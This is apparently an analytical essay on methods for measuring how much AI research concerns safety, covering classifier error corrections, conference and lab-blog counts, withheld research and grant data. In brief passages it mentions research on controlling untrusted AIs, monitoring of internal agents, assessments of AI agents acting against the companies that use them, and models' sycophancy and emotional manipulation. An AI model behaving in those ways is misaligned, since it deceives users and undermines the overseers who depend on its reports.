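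NeurIPS (2026) selected 88 journal papers for presentation at this year's conference. Searching their titles for "align" finds three papers, none of them about AI safety. They cover object detection, dividing images into regions that match text, and representations in models that handle images and text. The search also misses at least three papers that a broad definition of safety would include, on finding circuits inside models, detecting malicious prompts and detecting poisoned training data. Searching abstracts as well would probably find more of the relevant papers, but also more false matches.

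Requiring the full phrase "AI alignment", as the Shallow Review team did in its arXiv search, removes most false matches but misses more of the relevant work. The meaning of "alignment" has also widened to include almost any training on human preferences, even training that only makes answers more helpful or better formatted, so the same search collects a different mixture of work in 2026 than it did in 2019. "Persona" is just as ambiguous, and some authors use it for a simulated survey respondent.

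### Correcting for classifier errors

A classifier that reads abstracts can tell most of these meanings apart, but even a low error rate can distort the count for a rare subject. Suppose a classifier catches 80% of safety papers and wrongly flags 1% of all other papers. In a year with 10,000 papers, 200 of them on safety, it flags 160 safety papers and 98 others, for a measured share of 2.6% when the true share is 2%. If the number of safety papers doubles to 400 and the total stays the same, it flags 320 safety papers and 96 others, for a measured share of 4.2%. The measured share therefore rises by only about 60% when the true share doubles.

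In general:

measured share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

true share = (measured share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

For the first year this is (2.58% − 1%) / (80% − 1%) = 2%. The same calculation on 4.16% gives 4%. Epidemiologists use this formula to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test.

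The correction needs the false-alarm rate, which isn't one minus the precision, because precision also depends on how common the subject is. With the same error rates, the classifier in the example has a precision of 62% when safety papers are 2% of the corpus, 77% when they are 4% and 95% when they are 20%. ETO's precision of 73.1% comes from hand-labelled articles, many of which staff had gathered because they might concern safety, so it may not hold for AI research in general, where safety is much rarer.

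Measuring the false-alarm rate well enough also takes a lot of reading. Suppose the analyst checks 1,000 papers that aren't about safety and the classifier flagged ten of them. The estimated rate is 1%, but with a sample of that size the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. For the first year, the formula turns those two rates into true shares of 2.6% and 1.0%, respectively. A persona category that makes up a fraction of a percent of all papers would need a much larger sample. If the false-alarm rate exceeds the measured share, the formula gives a negative answer.

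The formula fails when the error rates change and the analyst keeps using the old ones, which is a more serious problem for measuring a trend. Suppose the true share stays at 2%, but more ordinary papers use "safe" and "aligned" in their abstracts, which raises the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2%. The classifier now flags 160 real safety papers and 196 others, a measured share of 3.6%. Correcting this with the old rate of 1% gives 3.2%, so the analyst reports that safety research's share has grown by more than half when only the vocabulary has changed. Recall can also change, for instance when relabelling makes persona papers easier to find. The remedy is to check a sample by hand for every year, or at least for the first and last, and to correct each year with its own rates.

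Some of the rules in ETO's classifier may use the publication year. If any of them count a recent date as evidence that an article is about safety, the classifier could find more safety research in later years even when the abstracts are no different. The formula also treats one set of human labels as correct, but when a second group of researchers independently labelled 256 of the articles, the two sets agreed 75% of the time.

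The tracker's write-up gives no measured error rates, but its 2019 figures put an upper limit on the false-alarm rate that year. The model flagged only nine of 2,701 papers, so even if all nine were mistakes, the rate was about 0.3%. At that rate, false alarms would account for at most 40 of the 999 safety papers in 2026. For half of the 2026 safety papers to be false alarms, the rate would have to exceed 4%, at least 13 times the 2019 rate. Drift on that scale seems unlikely for a model that reads whole abstracts, so most of the rise in safety papers is probably real. This argument doesn't cover the small subdomains. A few dozen misclassified papers could multiply the figure for control several times over, though they would hardly change the figure for interpretability.

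### Changes in the supply of papers

A count can also rise or fall because of changes in how papers get written or accepted. The easiest such change to document is the growth of the conferences. Paper Copilot's *NIPS statistics* shows that submissions to NeurIPS rose from 6,743 in 2019 to 15,671 in 2024. For the following year, NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) reports 21,575 submissions and 5,290 acceptances. The acceptance rate was 21% in 2019 and about 25% in 2025, so accepted papers grew roughly in line with submissions.

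ICLR and ICML have recently grown even faster. Together they accepted about 6,960 papers in 2025 (the tracker's total minus NeurIPS) and 11,979 in 2026, a rise of 72%. A subject whose paper count at the two conferences rose by 50% over the same period would have made up a smaller share of accepted papers in 2026 than in 2025.

Analysts who use submissions instead of acceptances have to check where the numbers come from. Paper Copilot's row for NeurIPS 2025 has 5,526 papers, 95% of them accepted, because it omits rejected papers unless their authors agreed to make them public. Treating 5,526 as the number of submissions would wrongly imply that submissions fell by two thirds in a year and that NeurIPS accepted almost every paper.

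Preprint counts have a more recent break. At the end of October 2025, arXiv announced that its computer science section would normally reject survey articles and position papers (papers that argue for a view) unless the authors could document successful peer review. 404 Media reported that arXiv was receiving "hundreds of review articles every month", many of them little more than annotated bibliographies, and blamed language models for making them easy to produce. arXiv described the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, but an analyst should still treat it as a break in the series, because counts depend on which papers arXiv accepts.

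The rule can affect a topic's share of preprints as well as the total. Suppose persona-framed work accounts for 40 of 200 safety preprints a month, and 12 of those 40 are surveys or position papers, compared with 16 of the other 160. If all 28 disappeared, the persona share would fall from 20% to about 16% even though the research had not changed. A young subject with many agendas and few experiments would lose the most. *The Guardrail*, a website that uses a language model to sort new arXiv safety preprints into ten categories each day, has a category for position papers that could shrink after the rule. The simplest fix is to remove surveys and position papers from every year before comparing.

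AI-assisted writing is harder to allow for, because nobody knows exactly which papers it affects. From shifts in word frequencies across 1.1 million papers, Liang, Manning and Zou (2025) estimated that by September 2024 language models had modified up to 22% of the text in computer science papers and up to 9% in mathematics papers. Their method works only because the vocabulary of papers has changed for reasons unrelated to their subject, and the same change could mislead a classifier.

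AI may also lead people to write more papers, but this is less certain. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) dated each author's adoption of AI from the first abstract that looked machine-assisted, then compared adopters' later output with that of similar authors who hadn't adopted it. On arXiv, adopters posted 36.2% more papers. But researchers may turn to AI when they already have a lot to write up, and an author who posts more papers has more chances to be identified as an adopter. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim to have shown causation. They also left out the core AI subfields, where most safety papers are, and their data end in June 2024.

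As a rough calculation, if 22% of computer science papers came from adopters, and adopters wrote 36% more than they otherwise would have, the total would be about 6% higher than without AI. The number of safety papers in the tracker more than tripled between 2023 and 2024, so AI-assisted writing can explain very little of that increase.

Brand (2026), in *Where is the acceleration of science?*, examined about 20 years of arXiv records and found only a slight acceleration in most fields after late 2022. The exception was arXiv's AI category, where the number of papers per year more than quadrupled. Authors who had been posting since before 2020 put their names on more papers, but mostly because they were working in larger teams, and the increase nearly vanished when Brand divided the credit for each paper among its authors. Brand also found that the share of sampled computer science papers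 mentioning language models rose from zero to more than 40%, which suggests that much of the growth in AI papers reflects what people study rather than how fast they write.

AI's effect on shares depends on whether it raises the output of some subjects more than others. In an extreme case, persona-framed work is 5% of papers, everyone who does it adopts AI and writes 36% more, and nobody else changes. The persona share then rises by 1.7 points to 6.7%, well short of the five-point rise in the running example. But the 36% comes from the models of 2023 and early 2024, and those of late 2026 can do much more of the work of producing a paper. Experiments that need only prompts and an existing model are probably the easiest to hand over to them, and much persona-framed research consists of such experiments.

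## Lab publication pages and research blogs

Conference counts leave out most of what AI labs post on their own websites. Counting those posts fills the gap and gives separate figures for each company, which is useful for claims about what labs did. But each lab chooses what to list and what to call a paper, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all opened new places to publish since 2024.

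### Finke's count

*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (Finke, 2026) estimates the share of three labs' published research that concerns safety. Finke's program collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic's (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Google's Gemini Flash 3 classified each item by title, giving probabilities that it was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke rounded the safety probability to zero or one and fitted a curve to each lab's safety share over time. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at DeepMind and fell steadily at Anthropic, which surprised Finke.

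Some of the weaknesses come from how items were classified. If the model gave a title 45% for safety, 30% for capabilities and 25% for other, the item counted as non-safety even though safety was its most likely topic. Some titles also don't make the subject clear, such as "Putting up Bumpers", an Anthropic post about catching and fixing misaligned models. The samples are small too. OpenAI's 59 posts average about six a year, so reclassifying one post can move a year's share by 17 percentage points.

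Readers of the LessWrong version found a bigger problem. The program had apparently covered Anthropic's main research page but not its alignment team's separate blog. One reader asked Claude for posts that appear only on that blog, and Claude listed 14 pieces of research, all from November 2024 or later. Omitting them therefore lowered Anthropic's measured safety share at the end of the period and helped produce the fall.

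Twelve of the 14 missing posts are from 2025. Suppose the program had found 40 Anthropic posts for that year, 16 of them (40%) about safety. Adding the missing 12 would raise the safety share to 28 out of 52, or 54%. If the share had been 55% the year before, the measured fall would shrink from 15 points to one. Finke's confidence intervals account for chance variation in a small sample, but not for a missing website.

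Another reader objected to the comparison with DeepMind, which publishes a lot of science unrelated to language models. Google DeepMind's 2026 blog posts include a map of DNA changes, a weather model and a music generator. If 40 of the 233 papers were about safety, 60 about other aspects of language models and 133 about everything else, safety would make up 17% of all the papers but 40% of those on language models. DeepMind's own tags wouldn't be a reliable way to decide which papers to count, since it filed a post about young innovators in India under "Responsibility & Safety".

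Finke accepted the point about the missing blog, said a second version would be needed and released the model's classifications for others to check. No second version seems to have appeared, and in June 2026 Finke's website still had the original figures. Finke had also suggested that the fall might only mean that Anthropic's product teams had started to post more. The count is therefore poor evidence that Anthropic turned away from safety research, though it doesn't show the opposite either.

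### Two studies of lab papers

An older study by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, shows how a search rule can miss public work. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, looked for papers on safe AI development that the same three labs published between January 2022 and July 2024. They found 80 and put each in the category that fitted best:

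| Category | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | 39% |
| Mechanistic interpretability | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness | 10 | 13% |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Unlearning | 2 | 3% |
| Model organisms of misalignment | 1 | 1% |

Two more categories, multi-agent safety and the control of untrusted AIs, had no papers. The count for control is out of date, as DeepMind has since published a roadmap for it and Anthropic has published several pieces of research on it. The study also analysed the labs' commercial incentives, partly to account for work they don't publish.

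The first version had only 61 papers in eight categories, because faulty code had excluded some papers. IAPS still gives those figures on its web page for the study. Anyone who used 61 as a baseline and repeated the search with working code would find 31% growth even if no new papers had been published.

The corrected version also has gaps. In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a LessWrong post linking to the study, DeepMind interpretability researcher Arthur Conmy said the data missed about half of DeepMind's interpretability output. Delaney replied that the study included a paper only if the company's website linked to it, or if its title on arXiv contained one of the chosen search terms and its first author listed the company as an affiliation. Most of the papers Conmy named met neither condition. A paper on sparse autoencoders, a common interpretability tool, can easily have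 a title that mentions neither safety nor interpretability.

Anthropic did better under the same rule. Its website labels its interpretability team's short "Circuit Updates" as papers, so the study counted them. It didn't count posts on the Alignment Forum that Conmy considered comparable. Delaney preferred to accept each company's use of the word "paper". This is consistent, but it makes the comparison depend on how each company labels its web pages.

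Conmy listed three missing papers, two posts and two more papers that would fit a looser definition of interpretability. Adding the first three would raise interpretability's share from 24% to 27%, and adding all seven would raise it to 30%. Delaney reasonably declined to add them, because correcting one lab's list after a complaint would have made the labs harder to compare.

The study offers little help with the running example. It has no category for work on a model's character, and it puts Constitutional AI, one of the clearest early cases of such work, under enhancing human feedback, a category that Conmy thought included almost any paper about further training that mentioned aligning something. The study also pools 31 months of papers, so it shows no trend, and its data predate most of the new blogs.

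*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period and defines safety research much more broadly. Its dataset contains 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. It classifies 1,178 of them as "safety and reliability" research. This category includes bias, privacy, policy and harms from products already in use, whereas Delaney and colleagues counted only technical work on developing safe systems.

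The team first kept only papers whose title or abstract contained a word from a list that included "safety", "testing" and "trust". This step removed about half the papers, and a language model then rejected most of the rest. After dividing credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, the team found that safety and reliability made up 16% of company papers and 12% of university papers. Company research had increasingly focused on alignment and testing, while work on bias had declined.

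The four-point gap between companies and universities is easy to misread and may not mean much. One table's "All Generative AI" row leaves out the safety papers, so dividing by it overstates the safety shares, giving 20% for companies and 14% for universities. The sources also differ, because the team added research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites but not from those of the other companies or the universities. Those two labs account for about 126 of the 1,527 company papers after the adjustment for authorship. If half of the 126 were about safety, the safety share at the other three companies would be about 14%, close to the universities' 12%.

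A dataset can omit even a famous paper. Strauss and colleagues noticed that their data lacked OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations. Adding it would barely change the number of papers but would raise OpenAI's total citations by nearly three quarters.

For the running example, the choice of corpus matters more than any single omission. Papers from outside Anthropic and OpenAI entered the corpus only if they mentioned terms such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". That rule excludes older research on goal-seeking agents without these terms, so the data can't show whether persona-framed work displaced it. The team observed that companies increasingly treat bias as part of a model's personality, which fits the claimed shift, but didn't count the papers that do so. The team's taxonomy would also scatter the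 evidence. It places sycophancy under "Post-Deployment Risks and Model Traits", but the classifier put several sycophancy papers under alignment and other categories.

### New places to publish

Labs now have more outlets for short or unfinished work than they had in 2022. In April 2024 Anthropic's alignment team released its first informal "Alignment Note", a format that Hatfield-Dodds introduced on the Alignment Forum for early-stage research. By the end of that year the team was posting on its own blog. OpenAI started one on 1 December 2025. DeepMind's safety researchers had long posted informal work on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, and they started a Substack newsletter in July 2026.

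| Opened | Venue | Possible false trend |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog | Safety appears to fall if the count omits the blog |
| June 2025 | Anthropic's Frontier Red Team blog | Work on cyber and biological risks appears to surge |
| December 2025 | OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog | OpenAI's safety output appears to jump |
| March 2026 | Anthropic's Science Blog | Safety's share of all posts falls |
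| July 2026 | DeepMind safety team's Substack | Summaries count again work already published elsewhere |
| September 2026 | DeepMind Institute | Essays for a general audience count as research |

A new blog can raise the safety share of a lab's publications even if its research doesn't change, and OpenAI's alignment blog is the clearest case. *Hello World*, the blog's first post, says the company's researchers want to share work that "otherwise wouldn't have been published". *Announcing OpenAI's Alignment Research Blog*, written by a member of the alignment team, reports that the writer found more safety research inside the company than expected, much of it too short or informal for the main blog. Suppose OpenAI published 20 items in 2025, eight of them about safety, and in 2026 did the same research but also released 30 safety notes on the new blog. The safety share would rise from 40% to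 76%.

Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* is harder to interpret because its list of entries starts before the blog did. It has 78 entries from April 2022 to July 2026, with 11 dated 2024 and 37 dated 2025. The early entries are mostly full papers that the team added afterwards. The first informal note dates from April 2024, and more follow from late 2024. Some of the tripling between 2024 and 2025 must therefore come from the lower bar for publication. It is impossible to tell how much from the list, since the team may also have grown.

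In the same list, the evidence for a persona shift depends on how the analyst defines the topic. None of the 22 entries before 2025 uses "persona" or "character" in its title or summary, compared with three of the 56 since then. This rise disappears if the analyst also includes research on training models to follow a constitution or a model specification, because the figures become two of 22 (9%) and four of 56 (7%). A search for "constitutional" would also wrongly add two entries on Constitutional Classifiers, which are defences against jailbreaks.

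The other new venues mostly publish work adjacent to safety research. Anthropic announced its science blog on 23 March 2026 in *Introducing our Science Blog* and published two other pieces there the same day. The DeepMind Institute opened on 16 September. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside Google. Its website carries an essay on reasoning transparency by two DeepMind safety researchers alongside essays on economic policy and utopianism. A count of technical safety research should probably exclude all of these, but an automatic scraper would collect them.

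### Rules for counting a lab's output

An analyst should first list every venue, including the forums where a lab's staff post, along with its opening date. Archived copies of each page help show whether an entry with an old date was there at the time or added later. The analyst should then count entries twice, once across all venues and once across only those that stayed open throughout the period. A trend that appears only in the first count may come from the new venues. But a flat second count doesn't prove that nothing changed, because researchers may have moved their work to the new venues.

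Removing duplicates takes more than matching titles. "Teaching Claude Why" is on both Anthropic's alignment blog and its main site. The alignment blog also lists a paper on influence functions and a summary of it under a different title, both dated August 2023. *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (Shah and Farquhar, 2026) covers nearly two years of the DeepMind team's research in one post, most of it already available elsewhere. The analyst should group all versions of a project and date it by the earliest one.

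The method of counting shared authorship can change a lab's total even more. In the conference tracker, Google DeepMind leads 42 safety papers but has at least one author on 107. Counting any affiliation gives a lab full credit for a paper on which one employee advised a group of students, while counting only papers the lab leads leaves out substantial help on other papers. Shah and Farquhar say their DeepMind team advised more than 70 pieces of outside work in two years, so the choice greatly affects that lab's total.

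Strauss and colleagues used fractional credit, which is a compromise. If two of a paper's ten authors work at DeepMind, the lab gets 0.2 of a paper. In their data, this reduced the companies' safety papers from 383 to 255 and the universities' from 795 to 438, which raised the companies' share from 33% to 37%. The method gives equal credit to an author who ran every experiment and one who commented on a draft. No rule is right for every purpose, but the analyst has to use the same one for every year.

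Affiliations also change when companies reorganise. Google merged its Brain group into DeepMind in April 2023, and Delaney and colleagues counted Brain's papers only after that date. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reported that a responsibility team of roughly 90 people would leave DeepMind for another part of Google in early September. The team's later papers could then be missing from a count of DeepMind's output, even if its members continue the same research. Counting Google and DeepMind together in every year avoids both breaks in the data.

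Posts and papers need different weights, but nobody knows the right ones. Finke suggested weighting by the number of authors or another estimate of effort. A simpler check is to try several weights and see whether the result changes. Suppose a lab publishes ten papers, two of them persona-framed, and 20 short notes, eight of them persona-framed. The persona share is 20% if notes are excluded, 27% if each counts as a quarter of a paper and 33% if each counts as a whole one. If the lab had published the same mix of papers but no notes in an earlier year, its persona share would have risen by anywhere from zero to 13 points, depending only on the weight given to notes.

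The last decision is which denominator to use. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page gives these post counts for the company's research teams: Alignment 50, Frontier Red Team 38, Interpretability 35, Societal Impacts 30, Engineering 29, Economics 28 and Science 20. The total is 230 if no post belongs to two teams. Alignment and interpretability together account for 37% of that total, or 40% without the Science posts, so a new science team can lower the safety share by three points even if the safety teams publish as much as before. For the running example, the denominator is safety research alone, which excludes the Science posts. The analyst still has to decide which of the Frontier Red Team's 38 posts count as safety research, as they include one on the origins of a widely used cryptographic standard.

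## Research that labs do not publish

An analyst who found every page on every lab's blogs would still miss the research that labs don't release. Outsiders don't know what share of its research a lab publishes. That share probably differs between topics, and for some topics it seems to have changed since 2024.

### Why labs hold work back

Competition gives labs the strongest reason to withhold safety research when the work also improves the product. If a lab finds a way to stop its coding model from cheating on tests, the model becomes both safer and more useful, so the lab has a reason to keep the method from its rivals. Delaney and colleagues raised this problem for safety research in general, and added that publication could inform foreign governments. Character training is an obvious candidate for secrecy, because people choose a chatbot partly for how it behaves, which makes a reliable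 method for shaping that behaviour worth money.

Security concerns apply mainly to work on attacks and defences. Delaney and colleagues thought that labs could publish interpretability research with few worries, but that some robustness research was safer unpublished because it could teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Tests for biological or cyber abilities raise a similar problem, since the questions themselves can be dangerous. Labs may also want to keep the details of their monitoring systems out of future models' training data.

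Legal exposure probably affects studies of harm to users more than other research. A plaintiff's lawyer could quote an early internal estimate of how often a chatbot encourages delusions, even if the estimate turned out to be wrong. Some of this work is framed in terms of the model's persona, because sycophancy and emotional manipulation are character traits. A lab could therefore be doing a lot of research on its model's worst traits while publishing mainly on the better ones.

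The last reason is that writing takes time. Small results, failed experiments and fixes for a particular product are the least likely to seem worth writing up. A former OpenAI employee wrote publicly that most of the company's safety work went unpublished. A researcher still there replied that OpenAI published most of its work on extinction-level risks, and that the rest mostly concerned practical problems such as hate speech and self-harm. The researcher also thought the company valued putting safeguards into products more than writing papers. If that is right, character work done for a product release is especially likely to be missing from a paper count.

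Labs also have a reason to publish safety work. Delaney and colleagues expected a good reputation for safety to help a company attract staff and customers. Research that makes models more capable brings less of this benefit and reveals more to competitors. A commenter on *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* pointed out that labs publish little of their work on improving frontier language models, so safety's share of their public output can be much higher than its share of their effort. For example, if a lab publishes six of its ten safety projects and nine of its 90 other projects, safety makes up 40% of its public output but 10% of its projects.

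In the running example, publicity may well favour persona-framed work over other safety research. Journalists and customers can understand a document about the character a company wants for its model, but few of them would read about monitoring internal coding agents. The company may still keep its training methods secret, so a count of published work could include many descriptions of good character and very few methods for producing it.

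### Evidence that publication rules have changed

The clearest report of a change came in spring 2025, when the Financial Times wrote that Google DeepMind had made its research harder to publish. The newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes the new rules as a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI. According to the Financial Times, papers that might expose flaws in a product or reveal a profitable method became especially hard to publish. DeepMind replied that it still supported publication and was revising its policies so that its teams could keep contributing to outside research.

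Much safety research involves looking for weaknesses in products, so the rules could have lowered its publication rate. Finke gives a little second-hand support for this in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, mentioning that safety researchers at DeepMind seemed to report more difficulty getting permission to publish. But an analyst can't calculate a rate from this without knowing how many papers the rules stopped or delayed.

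An embargo can create a false trend even if every paper eventually comes out. Suppose a team finishes one paper a month and has always published immediately. A six-month embargo begins in January. The papers from January to June come out between July and December, and the rest come out the following year. The team's annual count of published papers falls from 12 to six, then returns to 12. An analyst who compared only the second and third years would report that the team's output had doubled.

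At OpenAI, the published complaints are about policy and economics research. Miles Brundage, who had led the company's policy research, left in October 2024 and wanted more freedom to publish. He wrote in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next* that some constraints were reasonable and that he had helped write several versions of the company's rules, but that "for me the constraints have become too much". In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing negative findings from its economic research team. At least two employees left over this, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*. One of them, Tom Cunningham, had written in an internal message that the team was in effect working as the company's advocacy arm.

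None of this shows that OpenAI restricted technical safety research. That same month, it opened its alignment blog to publish notes that would otherwise have stayed internal. OpenAI may therefore have become more cautious about economic research while publishing more of its alignment research, and a single publication rate for the whole company would hide both changes.

The best evidence of research that Anthropic does not publish comes from what it removed from outside reports. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, studied how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Earlier in the year, METR had assessed the risk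 of AI agents acting against the wishes of the companies that use them, with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI taking part. *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, with exceptions noted in the text, no further redacted information had been important to METR's conclusions. The two assessments drew on different material, so the comparison is imperfect, but it fits the idea that companies guard research methods more closely than evidence about misbehaving models.

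### What publication rates do to a trend

Suppose a lab has 100 projects a year, always split equally between topics A and B, and its publication rates change:

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Projects on A | 50 | 50 |
| Share of A published | 60% | 40% |
| Public papers on A | 30 | 20 |
| Projects on B | 50 | 50 |
| Share of B published | 20% | 60% |
| Public papers on B | 10 | 30 |
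| B's share of public papers | 25% | 60% |

B's visible share rises by 35 percentage points, although the lab hasn't moved anyone between topics. If the publication rates had stayed at 60% for A and 20% for B, the bias would have been constant and B's visible share would have been 25% in both years. A general restriction on publishing that halved both rates would also have left the share at 25%, with 15 papers on A and five on B.

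Constant publication rates also preserve the direction of a real shift. If the lab had moved ten projects from A to B and kept its original rates, it would have published 24 papers on A and 12 on B. B's share of published papers would have risen from 25% to 33%, while its share of projects rose from 50% to 60%.

Fairly small changes in publication rates can matter for a rare topic. Suppose persona-framed work stays at 10% of a lab's safety projects, and the lab at first publishes 40% of all its projects. If it later publishes 64% of its persona work and still 40% of the rest, the persona share of its published projects rises from 10% to 15%, which would produce the whole five-point rise in the running example.

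An analyst who doesn't know the rates can still work out bounds on the true share. Take a lab with 30 public papers on A and 10 on B, and suppose the publication rate for each topic could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. B's true share is lowest if the lab published as much of B and as little of A as possible:

- B: 10 / 0.6 = about 17 projects
- A: 30 / 0.2 = 150 projects
- B's share: 17 / 167 = 10%

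It is highest in the opposite case:

- B: 10 / 0.2 = 50 projects
- A: 30 / 0.6 = 50 projects
- B's share: 50 / 100 = 50%

So the public papers, which show a share of 25%, are compatible with anything from 10% to 50%. Rearranging the earlier formula for survival rates gives the general rule:

true B/A = (public B / public A) × (publication rate of A / publication rate of B)

Only the ratio of the two topics' publication rates matters, and here it can be anything from one third to three. Rates between 10% and 30% would give the same bounds, so learning that a lab publishes little overall doesn't help much. An analyst needs to know whether the lab publishes research on one topic more readily than on another.

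These bounds are too wide to confirm most claimed shifts. If the same range of rates applied in a later year, B's visible share would have to rise from 25% to above 75% before the analyst could be sure that its true share had risen, because below that the ranges for the two years overlap.

A limit on how much the ratio of the two rates changed is more useful. If the analyst has good reason to think it changed by a factor of no more than 1.5 between the years, the visible ratio of B to A has to grow by more than that factor to show a real rise. It would have to go from 10 papers against 30 to more than 15 against 30, which is a visible share for B above 33%. In the table, the ratio of the rates changed by a factor of 4.5, from 3 to two thirds, so this assumption would have led the analyst to report a shift that hadn't happened.

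Staff may be able to help set such a limit without revealing anything confidential. An analyst could ask people on several teams how many of their last ten finished projects are public, then ask the same about 2022. The answers would be rough, and people forget abandoned projects, but they would still be better than assuming that the publication rates were equal.

### Other sources on unpublished work

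A system card is a document that a company releases with a new model to describe its tests and safeguards. If a card gives results from a test of sycophancy, somebody at the company ran that test, whether or not the company published a paper about it. But the card doesn't show whether the work took one person an afternoon or a team several months. A longer section on character in a later card doesn't show that more people work on the topic either, because the company may have used tests that others built.

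In risk reports, companies argue at greater length about whether their models are safe enough to use. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), issued in August, has an appendix on how the company monitors its own use of its models, including automated reviews of past activity and classifiers that block actions. A paper count could easily miss this work. Delaney and colleagues found no papers on controlling untrusted AIs from the three labs up to July 2024, so an analyst relying on their count would have had no baseline for it. The appendix shows that monitoring work exists, but its length doesn't indicate how many staff do that work. Comparing editions is also risky, because Anthropic says it has changed its risk thresholds, coverage dates and approach to redaction since the previous one.

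The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, grades companies in its AI Safety Index, partly from their answers to a questionnaire. Finke considered the index a much better version of his count of publications. It is certainly better for comparing safety practices, and companies' answers can reveal internal procedures they haven't described elsewhere. But the grades don't show how a company divides its effort. Companies can also decline to answer, so a practice that first appears in one edition may be years old.

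Legal disclosures have similar limits. SB 53, which California enacted in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model, with trade secrets removed if necessary. It doesn't require them to report how many researchers work on each topic. The law can also create a break in the data, because companies may publish new documents to comply with it that describe work they were already doing.

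Outside reviewers can see much more than the public. Anthropic supplied both redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Seeing unpublished material can change an assessment. After reading examples that Anthropic had withheld from its public August 2026 report, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that they thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

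Reviewers can sometimes see how a lab divides its effort, too. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic shared for the October assessment, which included staff interviews and the training compute used in each domain. An analyst could use compute to measure a research portfolio, though the reviewers were studying the speed of AI research, not how safety teams divide their time. Most readers can't check such figures. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, accepted in a letter of 4 December to a House of Commons committee that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify, but declined to provide the missing material. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day, asking to see the full report in confidence.

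This kind of access often depends on a company's consent. Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British safety institute for testing. A company that agrees to a review could let the reviewers publish the percentage of its safety staff working on each topic, in bands of ten percentage points if necessary. That would reveal much less to competitors than figures on training compute. If the reviewers used the same categories every year, the percentages would show a portfolio shift without the need to estimate a publication rate.

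## Grant databases

A grant leaves a record before the research begins, so funding data can include work that never becomes a public paper. The data also measure effort in dollars, which gives a large project more weight than a small one. But they cover only money that funders give to others, and funders list some grants late, some without a clear topic, and some not at all.

### Building a funding series

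To get yearly totals for each topic, an analyst would:

1. Download the records of every funder in scope and save a dated copy. Funders add and change old entries, so someone who downloads the same list a month later may get different totals.
2. Filter by programme, the part of the funder's budget that paid for the grant. This removes grants for malaria nets or farm animals, but programmes follow a funder's internal organisation and rarely match research topics.
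3. Sort the remaining grants by topic, using a written definition and a rule for dividing grants that cover several topics.
4. Assign each grant to a year. This could be the year of approval, the year of payment or the years in which the recipient spends the money.
5. Remove money that appears twice, then add up the rest.

### The October 2024 analysis

In October 2024 an outside analyst reviewed the public grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, and found $28 million for technical safety research in 2024, 68% of it for evaluations. Funding for all other technical work had fallen by 82.6% since 2022.

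These figures imply that evaluations received about $19 million and everything else about $9 million, down from about $51 million in 2022. Taken at face value, they would mean that the field's largest funder had almost stopped paying for alignment, interpretability and other technical work.

People who replied to the analysis pointed out four problems. The database didn't yet list some grants the funder had approved, and the year wasn't over. Much of the evaluation money came from a single call for proposals, so the mix partly reflected that call. The total also left out field-building, such as training new researchers, which the funder paid for through a different programme.

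Figures for the full year show how much the first three problems mattered. *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (Berger, 2025) put the funder's commitments to technical safety research at roughly $50 million for 2024. About $25 million of the technical team's spending went to benchmarks for AI agents. If those benchmarks were the only evaluations, evaluations made up about half of the total instead of 68%, and everything else received about $25 million instead of $9 million. Funding for everything else would then have fallen by about 50% since 2022, not 82.6%.

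This comparison is rough because the analyst's evaluation category may have included more than agent benchmarks, but the analyst seems to have been right that other technical funding fell and wrong about how much. Berger, the funder's chief executive, also thought technical spending in 2024 was too slow, and blamed trouble hiring senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants.

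### Scope and delay

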